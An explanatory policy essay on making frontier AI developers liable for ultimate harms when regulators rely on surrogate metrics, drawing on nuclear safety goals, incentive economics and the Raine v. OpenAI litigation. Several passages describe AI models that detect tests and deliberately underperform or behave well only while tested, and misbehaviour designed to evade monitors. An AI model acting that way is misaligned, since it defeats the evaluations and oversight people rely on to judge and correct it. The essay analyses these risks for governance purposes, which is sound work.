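# Liability for ultimate harms as a backstop when AI developers are regulated by surrogate metrics

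## What are surrogate metrics, and what is liability for the ultimate harm?

A surrogate metric is a measurable quantity that a regulator uses in place of the harm it cares about, because the harm is too rare to measure or occurs too late to wait for. The ultimate harm is the deaths, injuries and losses that the regulation exists to prevent. In nuclear power, the best-documented case, regulators use the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's fuel because they cannot wait to see how many people die. Regulators have begun to use test scores and estimated failure rates in the same way for artificial intelligence (AI), particularly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Liability for the ultimate harm requires whoever caused it to pay for it afterwards, and could serve as a backstop where the metrics are misleading.

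### Why nuclear regulators use surrogates

A coal-fired power station releases soot every day, so a regulator can observe the harm and, if it is too great, order a correction while the plant keeps running. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, contrasted this with nuclear power, where a single accident may exceed what society will accept. Thirty years without an accident at a reactor are also weak evidence that its yearly risk of one is one in a million rather than one in a thousand. Nuclear regulators therefore have to work from the expected probabilities and consequences of accidents.

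In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out the level of risk it was aiming for, after a presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had urged it to explain its safety philosophy. Its policy contains two "quantitative health objectives". For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant's boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

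Nobody can check these objectives by counting deaths near a plant, because the increase in deaths they allow is too small to detect. The US cancer death rate in 2018 was 155.6 per 100,000 people, so 0.1% of it is about 0.16 deaths per 100,000, while the statistical uncertainty in such rates is generally around 4 per 100,000. These figures come from a comment to the NRC by the Breakthrough Institute (2022), a research group that advocates new reactors. The institute was arguing against writing the health objectives into a licensing rule, but the arithmetic does not depend on that position. The NRC had commissioned a study of cancer near the facilities it licenses, but cancelled it after spending $1.5 million on planning, because a further $8 million pilot was unlikely to answer the basic questions.

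### From the health objectives to core damage

Engineers can calculate the risk instead of observing it, using probabilistic risk assessment, which follows each possible accident from the first equipment failure to the melting of fuel, the escape of radioactive material and the exposure of people nearby. The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) explains that the later steps take more time and give less certain results. Two surrogates make the calculation easier by stopping partway. Core damage frequency, the estimated yearly frequency of accidents that severely damage the reactor's fuel, stands in for the cancer objective. Large early release frequency, which covers accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, stands in for the prompt-death objective.

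To connect a release frequency with the risk of prompt death, the staff began from a sum over all accident sequences:

$$\text{yearly risk to one person} = \sum_n f_n \times p_n$$

Here $f_n$ is the frequency of a large early release through sequence $n$, and $p_n$ is the probability that such a release kills a given person within a mile. The staff replaced the sum with a single term by assuming that one sequence dominates. They took that sequence to be the worst case, in which the containment building opens wide early and the release is unfiltered. For $p$ they used the largest value in a risk assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia, about 3%. A frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year multiplied by 3% gives a risk of 3 in 10 million per year, a little over half of what the health objective allows.

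The cancer calculation has the same form, but the staff also assumed that the containment is already open, so that every case of core damage leads to a large release, though only after people have evacuated.

| | Prompt death, within 1 mile | Fatal cancer, within 10 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk per year | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Health objective (0.1% of that) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
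| Surrogate, per reactor-year | Large early release below 1 in 100,000 | Core damage below 1 in 10,000 |
| Assumed probability of death, given the accident | 3% | 0.4% |
| Resulting risk at the surrogate's limit | 3 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million |

The core damage figure was already in use when the 2007 calculation confirmed that it was strict enough. Hossein Nourbakhsh traces its history in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). An advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 as a goal for large-scale fuel melting in 1980. The Commission adopted the figure on a trial basis in 1983, left it out of the final policy in 1986, and took it up again in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

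White reworked the derivation and found that, contrary to its assumptions, no single accident sequence dominates the risk even at Surry. The release behind the 3% figure accounts for 8% of that plant's risk of prompt death, and the release behind the 0.4% figure accounts for only 0.2% of its cancer risk. All the data come from one large water-cooled reactor, and White doubts that they suit a microreactor, which holds a tiny fraction of the radioactive material. These errors mostly make the result more cautious, because the staff applied a near-worst probability of death to every accident.

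Later research suggests that the caution is very large. *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), a report by the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, uses newer NRC accident studies in which cores melt more slowly and people have more time to leave. For one of the plants studied, a large early release frequency right at the limit would give a risk of prompt death more than 20,000 times below the health objective. The report concludes that this frequency "may not be a very meaningful risk metric". The studies covered selected severe accidents at three plants, so the exact factor deserves little weight. Even so, an operator could improve or worsen this surrogate considerably and hardly change the number of people likely to die promptly.

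The NRC's risk figures omit some harms and causes of harm. Nourbakhsh recounts that the NRC has no goal for land contamination, although its staff cited Chernobyl in 1997 as evidence that this can be a major consequence of an accident. The Commission left sabotage out of its 1983 policy because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. In 1990 it agreed that the quality of a plant's operation is vital to safety but could not be quantified as other factors were. It decided in the same year that risk figures were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and it has kept them as guidance alongside detailed rules on design and operation. A rule that the NRC proposed in October 2024 would go further for new reactors by requiring applicants to propose their own comprehensive risk metric and show that they satisfy it.

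### Surrogates for AI

The most common surrogate for AI is the result of a dangerous-capability test. A developer gives its model tasks that would help someone do something harmful, such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and compares the results with a threshold in its own safety framework. A model that crosses the threshold is supposed to get stronger safeguards. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), published attempts to estimate AI risk, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, largely stop at measuring capabilities. The paper treats a capability score as an input to a risk estimate. The amount of harm also depends on who the attackers are, what they target and which steps they must still complete without the model. Nobody has validated the link between laboratory scores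 and harm in the world, and the paper lists this as a task for future research. The score may not measure the capability well either, since performance on one benchmark usually reflects several abilities at once.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they fail to stop it, needs a different kind of measure. A developer can plant misbehaviour in the record of a model's work, such as a concealed flaw in software, and measure the share of planted cases that its monitoring catches. A catch rate of 95% is good evidence of how well the monitoring catches planted flaws. It does not prove that the monitoring would catch misbehaviour that a model produces unprompted, which may look quite different and which the model may have designed to evade the monitor.

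A direct estimate of risk is the closest AI counterpart to core damage frequency. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) proposed a procedure in which assessors trace pathways from a system's capabilities to harm in society, then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Touzet and colleagues sketch how a regulator might compare such estimates with a tolerance level fixed in advance before certifying a model for deployment. These estimates at least measure harm itself, but they are hard to support with evidence. Engineers who assess a power grid can combine the known failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and Wisakanto and colleagues add that testing gives only limited insight into a system's latent risks.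 They also criticize current safety evaluations for often leaving their assumptions undocumented, since a single false assumption about the system or its safeguards may invalidate the whole assessment.

In nuclear regulation, NRC staff could estimate deaths from core damage because decades of accident research and many plant assessments had produced rough figures for the link between them, the 3% and 0.4% in the table. AI has no established figure for the probability that a model with a given test score contributes to a mass-casualty attack, or that a monitor with a given catch rate misses the one action that matters. Deliberate misuse also resembles sabotage, a risk the NRC set aside in 1983 as unmeasurable.

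### Goodhart's law and gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gaming here means improving a surrogate metric without reducing the ultimate harm.

A developer can game a surrogate metric in several ways. It can train a model on material that resembles the test, tune its monitor to the kind of flaw its own staff like to plant, or run a dangerous-capability test with so little effort that the score stays under the threshold. If the metric is an estimated risk, the developer can revise the assumptions. An example from nuclear power shows how much a calculated figure can change. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, compared Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and the same owner. The first calculations made an accident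 at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as at Sequoyah. Later calculations made it twice as likely.

That was not necessarily gaming. EPRI reports that when a few plants in the 1990s submitted figures implying a risk of prompt death close to the health objective, further examination traced the results to overcautious assumptions in the operators' submissions. Recalculation can correct a bad estimate or make a plant look safer than it is, and an outsider who sees only the final number will struggle to tell which happened.

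An AI model may also make its own score misleading by changing its behaviour during a test, which a reactor's pipes and valves do not do. Wisakanto and colleagues note that general-purpose systems can modify their behaviour through situationally aware reasoning, which means using information about their circumstances. A model that detects a test could deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous skills, or behave well only during the test. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it, so the company may report the result in good faith.

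Both the developer and the model can game a surrogate metric, but only the developer is liable. The prospect of paying large damages may persuade managers not to run a weak test. It affects the model's behaviour only if the developer responds by looking harder for signs that the scores are false.

### Liability rules and damages

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people who suffer harm sue whoever is legally responsible for it, even if they had no contract with them. Suppose a hacker uses a developer's model to disable a hospital's computers, and patients die. The liability rule determines what the patients' families must prove.

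Under negligence, a defendant is liable only if it took less than reasonable care. The families would have to show, for example, that a reasonable developer would have tested the model further or built in a safeguard that this developer left out. Under strict liability, which courts have long applied to activities such as blasting with explosives, a defendant is liable for the harm it caused, however careful it was. The developer's precautions would not matter, but the families would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths, and the developer would probably contest that because an intruder's actions intervened.

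Compensatory damages equal the victims' loss. A court can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but American courts generally reserve these for conduct much worse than carelessness, such as reckless disregard for other people's safety.

Courts award damages of either kind after the harm, whereas licences, test thresholds and inspections apply before it. Regulators need surrogates because they must predict harm when deciding whether a model may go on sale. A court can measure the actual losses and needs no surrogate, although it still has to decide who caused them and can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. Damages also come too late to help the people killed, so liability can save lives only if the threat of damages makes developers more careful beforehand.

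The proposal would still require frontier developers to meet surrogate metrics before they release a model, but would also make them liable for the ultimate harm as a backstop. A developer that gamed its metrics would then owe the same damages for a disaster as one that never met them.

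## Why would paying for the harm remove the gain from gaming a metric?

Damages depend on the losses, not the score, so a developer that expects to pay for the whole harm gains nothing from a better score unless the work behind it also makes the harm less likely. Economists developed most of this argument decades ago in studies of how to pay workers and how accident law affects behaviour.

### Paying for what can be measured

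*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while critics thought they would drill the basic skills tested and neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The article also mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. This was pure gaming, whereas drilling at least teaches students something.

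In their model, an agent such as a teacher or a builder divides effort among several tasks, and the principal, who wants the work done, can measure only some of them. When the tasks compete for the agent's time, rewarding one draws effort away from the others. The reward for a measurable task should therefore be weaker when the other tasks are harder to measure.

Sometimes it is best not to reward performance at all. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but cannot easily measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder can shift effort freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all their effort into punctuality, so a fixed fee works better.

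A regulator could not safely follow the homeowner's example and drop its tests. The fixed fee works in the model because the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the homeowner asks. A frontier developer racing its competitors to release a product may not do much safety work unprompted.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that these distortions arise even when the agent is indifferent to risk. A contract that rewards something other than the principal's objective will generally give the agent the wrong incentives. How well the contract works depends on how the measure relates to that objective.

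The usual remedy is to have the agent keep the whole gain or bear the whole loss, as an owner would. Holmstrom and Milgrom, crediting Baker, point out that this fails when nobody can observe the gain or loss well enough to write it into a contract. Regulators of rare disasters face that difficulty, but a court acting after the disaster usually does not, so liability can put the developer in an owner's position.

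### A developer with two kinds of effort

Suppose a developer spends $s$ dollars on real safety and $g$ dollars on gaming the test. Its test score is $a(s) + b(g)$, where both terms rise with spending, with diminishing returns. The probability of a disaster, $p(s)$, falls as $s$ rises and does not depend on $g$. The disaster would cause a loss of $H$.

If the regulator fines the developer $k$ dollars for every point by which its score falls short of a target $T$, the developer minimises

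$$s + g + k\,[\,T - a(s) - b(g)\,]$$

for as long as it is below the target. It spends on safety until another dollar lowers the fine by only a dollar, and it spends on gaming up to the same point. Neither $p$ nor $H$ appears in the expression, so the developer would make the same choice if the disaster were ten times as large. Raising the fine brings more real safety and more gaming together. Holmstrom and Milgrom note the same problem for any agent who can manipulate a measure at some cost: the best reward is a compromise between the real work it encourages and the effort it wastes.

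If the developer instead pays for the whole harm, and faces no test, it minimises

$$s + g + p(s)H$$

When the developer pays for the harm, a dollar spent on gaming adds a dollar to its total cost without reducing the expected damages, $p(s)H$, so it spends nothing on gaming. It spends on safety until another dollar lowers the expected damages by exactly a dollar. The developer's total cost also equals society's, which is the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, so the developer's cheapest choice is also the best one for society.

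*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of tort law, gives the same expression for anyone under strict liability. The result still holds when care has many parts, including some that a court cannot observe, because the court does not have to judge the care. It only has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was.

Suppose a developer can pass a regulator's test in two ways. Real safety work costs $100 million and leaves a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $20 billion. Gaming the test costs $10 million and leaves the chance at 1%, where it would be if the developer did nothing. The model earns the same revenue either way.

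| | Real safety | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of passing the test | $100 million | $10 million |
| Chance of the disaster | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $200 million |
| Developer's total, test alone | $100 million | $10 million |
| Developer's total, full liability | $120 million | $210 million |

With the test alone, the developer saves $90 million by gaming and exposes other people to an extra $180 million of expected harm. With full liability, it pays for that extra harm, so real safety becomes $90 million cheaper than gaming. Without a test, a fully liable developer would have no reason to game, because doing nothing would cost it $200 million in expected damages, $10 million less than gaming. Real safety would still cost less than either.

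### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

A regulator with enough information could order each developer to take the right precautions, without needing damages. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a regulator that can enforce a standard of care but does not know how much harm each firm might do. It has to set a single standard, and the best one suits a firm of average risk, so less risky firms take too much care and riskier ones take too little. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes can use what it knows about its own operations to choose its precautions.

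In the example, real safety work costs $90 million more than gaming the metric and lowers the risk of disaster by 0.9 percentage points, so it is worth the money if the disaster would cost more than $10 billion. The extra work would save $45 million of expected harm, half of what it costs, for a model that could do $5 billion of damage, and $315 million for one that could do $35 billion. A regulator that cannot tell these models apart has to require the work for both or for neither.

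The regulator in Shavell's model can see whether a firm meets the standard, but a regulator that relies on test scores may not, since a gamed score can look just like an honest one. Bhole and Wagner (2008), in *The joint use of regulation and strict liability with multidimensional care*, model a situation closer to AI regulation. Firms in their model take some precautions that a regulator can observe and some that it cannot, and a firm that causes harm may escape paying for it. They conclude that using regulation and strict liability together can improve welfare even when every firm has enough money to pay. Tests can make firms take the visible precautions, and the threat of damages gives them a reason to take the others.

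The same gap in knowledge is central to Weil's argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Weil compares AI with climate change, where a government can tax each tonne of carbon dioxide because emissions are easy to measure and each tonne's contribution to the damage is fairly well understood. Nobody can say how much risk a particular decision at an AI company adds, so there is no comparable quantity to tax. Weil argues that the harm itself will often be easier to trace, which makes it the better thing to charge for.

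Weil adds that government agencies are less able than the companies to understand frontier models, and that rules are good at spreading established precautions but poor at getting companies to look for new ones. A company that expects to pay for whatever risk remains has a reason to keep looking. This matters more for AI than for a mature technology because, as Weil says, nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. For the same reason, a developer may know more than the regulator and still know very little about the chance of a disaster.

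A test also gives the regulator little information about how widely a developer will release a model. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished how carefully people do an activity from how much they do it. Drivers who must pay for every injury they cause will drive carefully, and they will also skip trips that are worth less to them than the expected cost of injuries. Similarly, a developer that must pay for harm has to weigh expected damages against the profit from each new group of users or each new tool it connects to the model. If the test is the only requirement, a developer whose model has passed can release it to any number of users without paying for the added harm.

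### Gaming that liability leaves in place

When liability is only a backstop, a developer still has to pass the regulator's test. Suppose the regulator in the example also requires $30 million of checks for a danger that this particular model does not pose, and the developer can fake the results for $5 million. Under full liability, the developer's cheapest option is to do the real safety work and fake the extra checks. This costs $125 million, including expected damages, compared with $150 million for doing everything honestly. The chance of a disaster is 0.1% either way.

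Liability therefore removes the gain from gaming that leaves people at more risk than honest compliance would, but a developer can still gain by gaming the metric to avoid expensive steps that do not lower the risk. In the model, let $s^*$ be the amount that a fully liable developer would spend on safety without a test. If $s^*$ is enough to pass, the developer has no reason to game the test. If it is not, the developer compares the net cost of raising its score through real safety work with the net cost of doing so through gaming. Just above $s^*$, another dollar spent on real safety still saves almost a dollar in damages, so the first few extra points have a low net cost. The developer turns to gaming only when further safety work saves much less than it costs, and its safety spending never drops below $s^*$.

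That last result depends on safety work and gaming not competing for the same resources. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that tasks do compete, and for AI they may well be right. If the few engineers who understand a model's safeguards spend months tuning it for a badly designed test, real safety work becomes slower and more expensive. A fully liable developer might then do less safety work than it would have without the test. Only a better test would solve this, because the developer cannot sell the model until the model passes.

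Some gaming directly raises the risk of harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a metric further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They treat the metric as the true goal plus an error, and examine the options with the highest scores. When the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score still indicates a better result, but more and more weakly. When very large errors are common enough, a higher score among these options can go with a worse result.

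A developer could produce the strong form by repeatedly training a model on material that resembles the regulator's test. The model might learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them, which would make it more dangerous than a model without this training. Under full liability, the developer would pay for any extra harm the model caused, as well as for the training. If it had to game some part of the test, it would have reason to choose a method that did not make the model worse.

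Even gaming that leaves the risk unchanged can mislead regulators, who may use the same scores to compare models or to decide where to inspect. The developer also decides for itself which steps are useless. If a danger it dismissed turns out to be real, faking the checks was harmful, even though the developer did not intend to take a larger risk.

### The developer's own estimate of the risk

A developer does not learn from rare disasters the way a shop learns where to set prices, by losing customers whenever it raises them. A developer that games the test for ten models in a row, each with a separate 1% chance of disaster, has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. If it does the real safety work instead, that chance is 99%. Ten releases without a disaster are therefore very weak evidence that a developer is being careful.

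Weil notes that the incentive works through the expectation of liability, so a developer that underestimates its liability has too weak an incentive. In the example, a developer that put the risk after gaming at 0.5% instead of 1% would expect gaming to cost $110 million in total and real safety to cost $120 million, so it would game the test despite facing full liability. It would choose real safety only if its estimate were above 0.55%, and few people could defend an estimate of such a risk to within a factor of two.

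An extension of Shavell's 1983 model covers this case. In it, the size of the harm depends partly on something the regulator knows and the firms do not. Firms that underestimate the harm take even less care than their chances of escaping payment would suggest. Firms that overestimate it take more care, which can offset other weaknesses in the incentive. So errors in both directions might roughly cancel across an industry.

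Competition makes that less likely. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warn that, similarly, the companies most eager to release models under liability will be those that judge their own models safest, whether or not they are right.

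Five developers might estimate the chance of disaster after gaming at 0.4%, 0.7%, 1%, 1.3% and 1.6%, which average to the true figure of 1%. Only the developer with the 0.4% estimate expects gaming to cost less than real safety, $90 million compared with $120 million. That developer also has the least reason to delay a release or limit the number of users, and the other four being careful doesn't protect the public from its model.

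*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommended compulsory insurance for AI developers partly to reduce this effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) added that overconfidence is common in young industries with many venture-backed companies. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the conclusion, but van der Merwe and colleagues raise the same concern while arguing mainly for regulation. Neither Trout nor van der Merwe and colleagues measure how far frontier developers misjudge their risks. The argument rests on what economists know about auctions and psychologists know about founders, which makes it plausible.

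Managers may also discount a disaster they foresee. Trout quotes John Downer, who has written a book on catastrophic technologies, on the mismatch between how rarely accidents happen and how briefly people hold their jobs. If the risk in the example is spread evenly over ten years, a manager who expects to leave after four and ignores any later damages counts only 40% of the expected total. To that manager, gaming appears to cost $90 million and real safety $108 million. Slow courts make this worse, since van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can come years or even decades after the claim. Shareholders who thought further ahead could correct the manager, but only if they knew the company had gamed its tests.

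A liable developer has a reason to improve its own forecast. With the regulator's test alone, an accurate result is useful to the developer only if it is a pass. With full liability, the developer can use a bad result to avoid damages it would otherwise have to pay, so an honest private test may be worth running even if the official one is easy to game. This does not help if the model behaves differently whenever it detects a test. The developer's private results would then be wrong in the same way as the regulator's, and it would underestimate the risk however much it feared a lawsuit.

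### Conditions for the argument

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI, developers' greater knowledge of the risk favours liability, but they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay for the harm, which counts against it. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment usually need direct regulation as well.

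The model above left out these weaknesses by having the developer pay $H$ whenever a disaster happens. Shavell's 1983 model allows for two of them by replacing the harm with $q \min\{h, y\}$, where $q$ is the probability that victims sue, $h$ is the harm and $y$ is the firm's assets. With room for the developer's own estimate of the risk, $\hat{p}(s)$, and for the value that a court puts on the harm, $v$, the developer's total becomes

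$$s + g + \hat{p}(s)\, q \min\{v, y\}$$

where $q$ now stands for the probability that someone traces the harm to the developer and sues successfully. Full payment for the harm requires five conditions:

- Someone traces the harm to the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a person whose bank login a criminal steals with the help of an AI system, and who may never learn that AI played any part. Weil describes a longer chain, in which one company publishes a model, foreign laboratories learn from it, and a rival hurries out a dangerous system in response. No court is likely to hold the first company liable for what the rival's system does.
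- The victims sue and win. They may not try if the harm is spread thinly over many people or several countries.
- The court values the harm in full. Damage to an election or to the reliability of public information does not translate easily into injuries and lost property. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair or socially undesirable.
- The developer can pay. One that would go bankrupt first has no reason to count losses beyond its assets.
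- The people who make the decisions foresee the payment and care about it when they decide how much to spend on safety.

A shortfall in one condition does not necessarily remove the incentive for real safety. In the example, real safety costs the developer $90 million more than gaming but saves it $180 million in expected damages, so it remains the cheaper choice as long as the developer counts more than half of the expected harm. But shortfalls multiply, so a developer that estimates every risk at 70% of its true value and expects to pay for 70% of any harm it causes counts only 49% of the expected harm. Gaming would then appear cheaper, at a total of $108 million compared with $109.8 million for real safety.

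## Must the liability be strict, or would negligence do?

Unlike strict liability, negligence requires a court to judge how careful the developer was, and safety test results are natural evidence of care. A developer that satisfied the regulator with a gamed score may then persuade a jury with it too, and pay nothing for the disaster.

### Passed tests as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

OpenAI has already defended itself in court with its test results. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco over the suicide of their teenage son Adam, which they say ChatGPT encouraged. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) claims both negligence and strict product liability.

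OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including with "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health". OpenAI said that the model passed, and pointed to its published safety scorecard.

The parents give a different account of the same tests. They allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time to test the model for flaws. Even if these allegations are true, OpenAI may have rushed the evaluation without gaming it. But a jury that heard both accounts would have to decide how much passing the tests proves if the company cut them short.

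Even under strict product liability, a jury may have to consider whether the manufacturer was careful. A manufacturer is strictly liable only if its product was defective. Courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careful. Ramakrishnan adds that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

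The Raines' case is now one of many coordinated suits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a judge had agreed to coordinate 12 suits and had paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The Superior Court of California's order (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. In July the families' lawyers expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift thought the litigation could last years. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

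These cases may settle before a court rules on how much a passed test counts. Character.AI (another chatbot company) and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five similar suits. Test results still matter in a settlement, because the amount depends on how each side expects a jury to weigh them.

### The running example in a negligence court

In the running example, real safety work costs $100 million and leaves a 0.1% chance of a $20 billion disaster, while gaming the test costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance. If the court treats a passed test as proof of reasonable care, the developer pays no damages either way. Gaming the test is then $90 million cheaper, as it would be if there were no liability.

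A court that could see what the developer did would instead find it negligent for gaming the metric. Real safety work costs $90 million more than gaming and prevents $180 million of expected harm, so a reasonable developer would have done it. A developer that did the work would owe nothing, even if the disaster happened anyway.

| Developer's expected total | Real safety | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, court trusts the test | $100 million | $10 million |
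| Negligence, court sees the actual care | $100 million | $210 million |
| Strict liability | $120 million | $210 million |

Negligence deters gaming slightly better than strict liability if the court can judge without error whether the developer was careful. Under negligence, gaming costs the developer $110 million more than real safety, compared with $90 million more under strict liability. The $20 million difference is the expected damages that a careful developer avoids under negligence.

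Real courts will fall somewhere in between. Let $d$ be the probability that a court recognises the gaming after a disaster, and assume for now that it never mistakes a careful developer for a careless one. In millions of dollars, the gaming developer's expected total is

$$10 + 200d$$

This is more than the $100 million cost of real safety only if $d$ is above 45%. Negligence would deter gaming as strongly as strict liability only if the court recognised gaming 90% of the time. Both figures rise if courts sometimes blame careful developers by mistake. If the developer discounts the harm for other reasons, the 45% threshold also rises but the 90% figure does not. A developer that counts only 70% of the expected damages would still choose real safety under strict liability, but under negligence it would do so only if $d$ were above 64%.

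A court has some advantages over a regulator in spotting a gamed test. It knows what went wrong, and the victims' lawyers can demand internal messages and question employees under oath. Ramakrishnan expects that the families of people whom a chatbot pushed towards suicide could usually find enough evidence of carelessness to get their case to a jury. The families also have good reason to look for it, because juries tend to award more when the defendant behaved badly.

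Explaining the evidence may be harder than finding it. Ramakrishnan notes that few people outside the leading companies understand frontier models well enough to testify about them. Many independent testers used to work for those companies, may still own shares in them and need their permission to study the models. A jury that could not follow arguments about how the developer ran its test might trust the published score. Nobody has measured how often courts would recognise a gamed AI test, so there is little basis for assuming 90%, or even 45%.

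Negligence also affects the advice that a company's lawyers give. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence motivates developers better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt them, and points out that a general counsel can tell managers that following the best testing practices will help protect the company in court. That advice is useful if those practices lower the risk, but it encourages managers to game the tests if a good score is enough to win in court. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the incentive depends on how closely a court's view of reasonable care follows real reductions in risk.

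### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argues for strict liability in two papers, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026) and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming 2027). The model is the common-law rule for blasting and for keeping wild animals, under which the owner of a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage. Both activities carry a serious danger that reasonable care cannot remove, and Weil argues that the same is true of frontier AI.

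In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil says that some AI failures will come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. In those cases "negligence doctrine has no purchase", because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. In one example, a 0.1% chance of disaster remains after all known safety work. If $5 million of research could halve that chance, a strictly liable developer would fund it to save $10 million in expected damages. A developer liable only for negligence would gain nothing from the research, unless it expected a court to consider it part of reasonable care.

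This argument is especially strong when the model itself games the test. Suppose a developer tests its model honestly, but the model detects the test and hides a dangerous tendency. A court applying a negligence standard would probably find that the developer took reasonable care, because it tested honestly and got a clean score. The victims' lawyers could search every internal message and find no sign of gaming. Under strict liability, the developer would still have to pay, so it would have a reason to find out whether the clean score was genuine, although plaintiffs could later use what it found. Negligence would cover such cases only once methods for detecting this behaviour were known and courts expected developers to use them.

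Weil also argues that negligence covers only how carefully a developer builds or releases a dangerous model, not the decision to build or release it. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disagrees. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played there without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. Ramakrishnan adds that under California's standard jury instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, without separating the decision to do something from the way of doing it.

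Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer had argued that its model's harmful behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. In each case examined, the developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions. This is a good answer to Weil's worry that developers will escape liability by pleading ignorance. But a developer can use a gamed metric to support the claim that it took reasonable precautions.

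In a negligence case, the court has to weigh the model's benefits against the risk that a reasonable developer would have seen at the time of release. A low score on a dangerous-capability test makes that risk look small, so the victims must discredit the score to show that the release was careless. Under strict liability, the developer has to weigh the benefits and risks itself, and a score it knows to be false doesn't help it do that.

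The comparison with tigers and blasting works better for a model that escapes its developer's control than for one that a criminal misuses. Ramakrishnan notes that American courts generally refuse to hold sellers of dangerous items, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. The latest edition of the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American common law, also excludes activities in common use from this kind of strict liability. As more companies build models with dangerous capabilities, it will be easier for developers to argue that the exclusion covers them. A legislature could impose strict liability despite both rules, but a judge would find that difficult.

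### Benefits that the developer does not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, while other people get much of the benefit. A chatbot that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine will help many people, but a few may use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer must pay for every such injury, it may train the model to refuse far more questions than it should. Ramakrishnan adds that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market.

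Suppose the model in the running example earns $110 million before safety spending and damages, and is worth another $30 million to people who do not pay for it. With real safety work, the model's total cost, including expected harm, is $120 million. Society would gain $20 million if the model were released, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million and so would not release it. Under negligence, a careful developer would not owe damages, so it would make $10 million and release the model.

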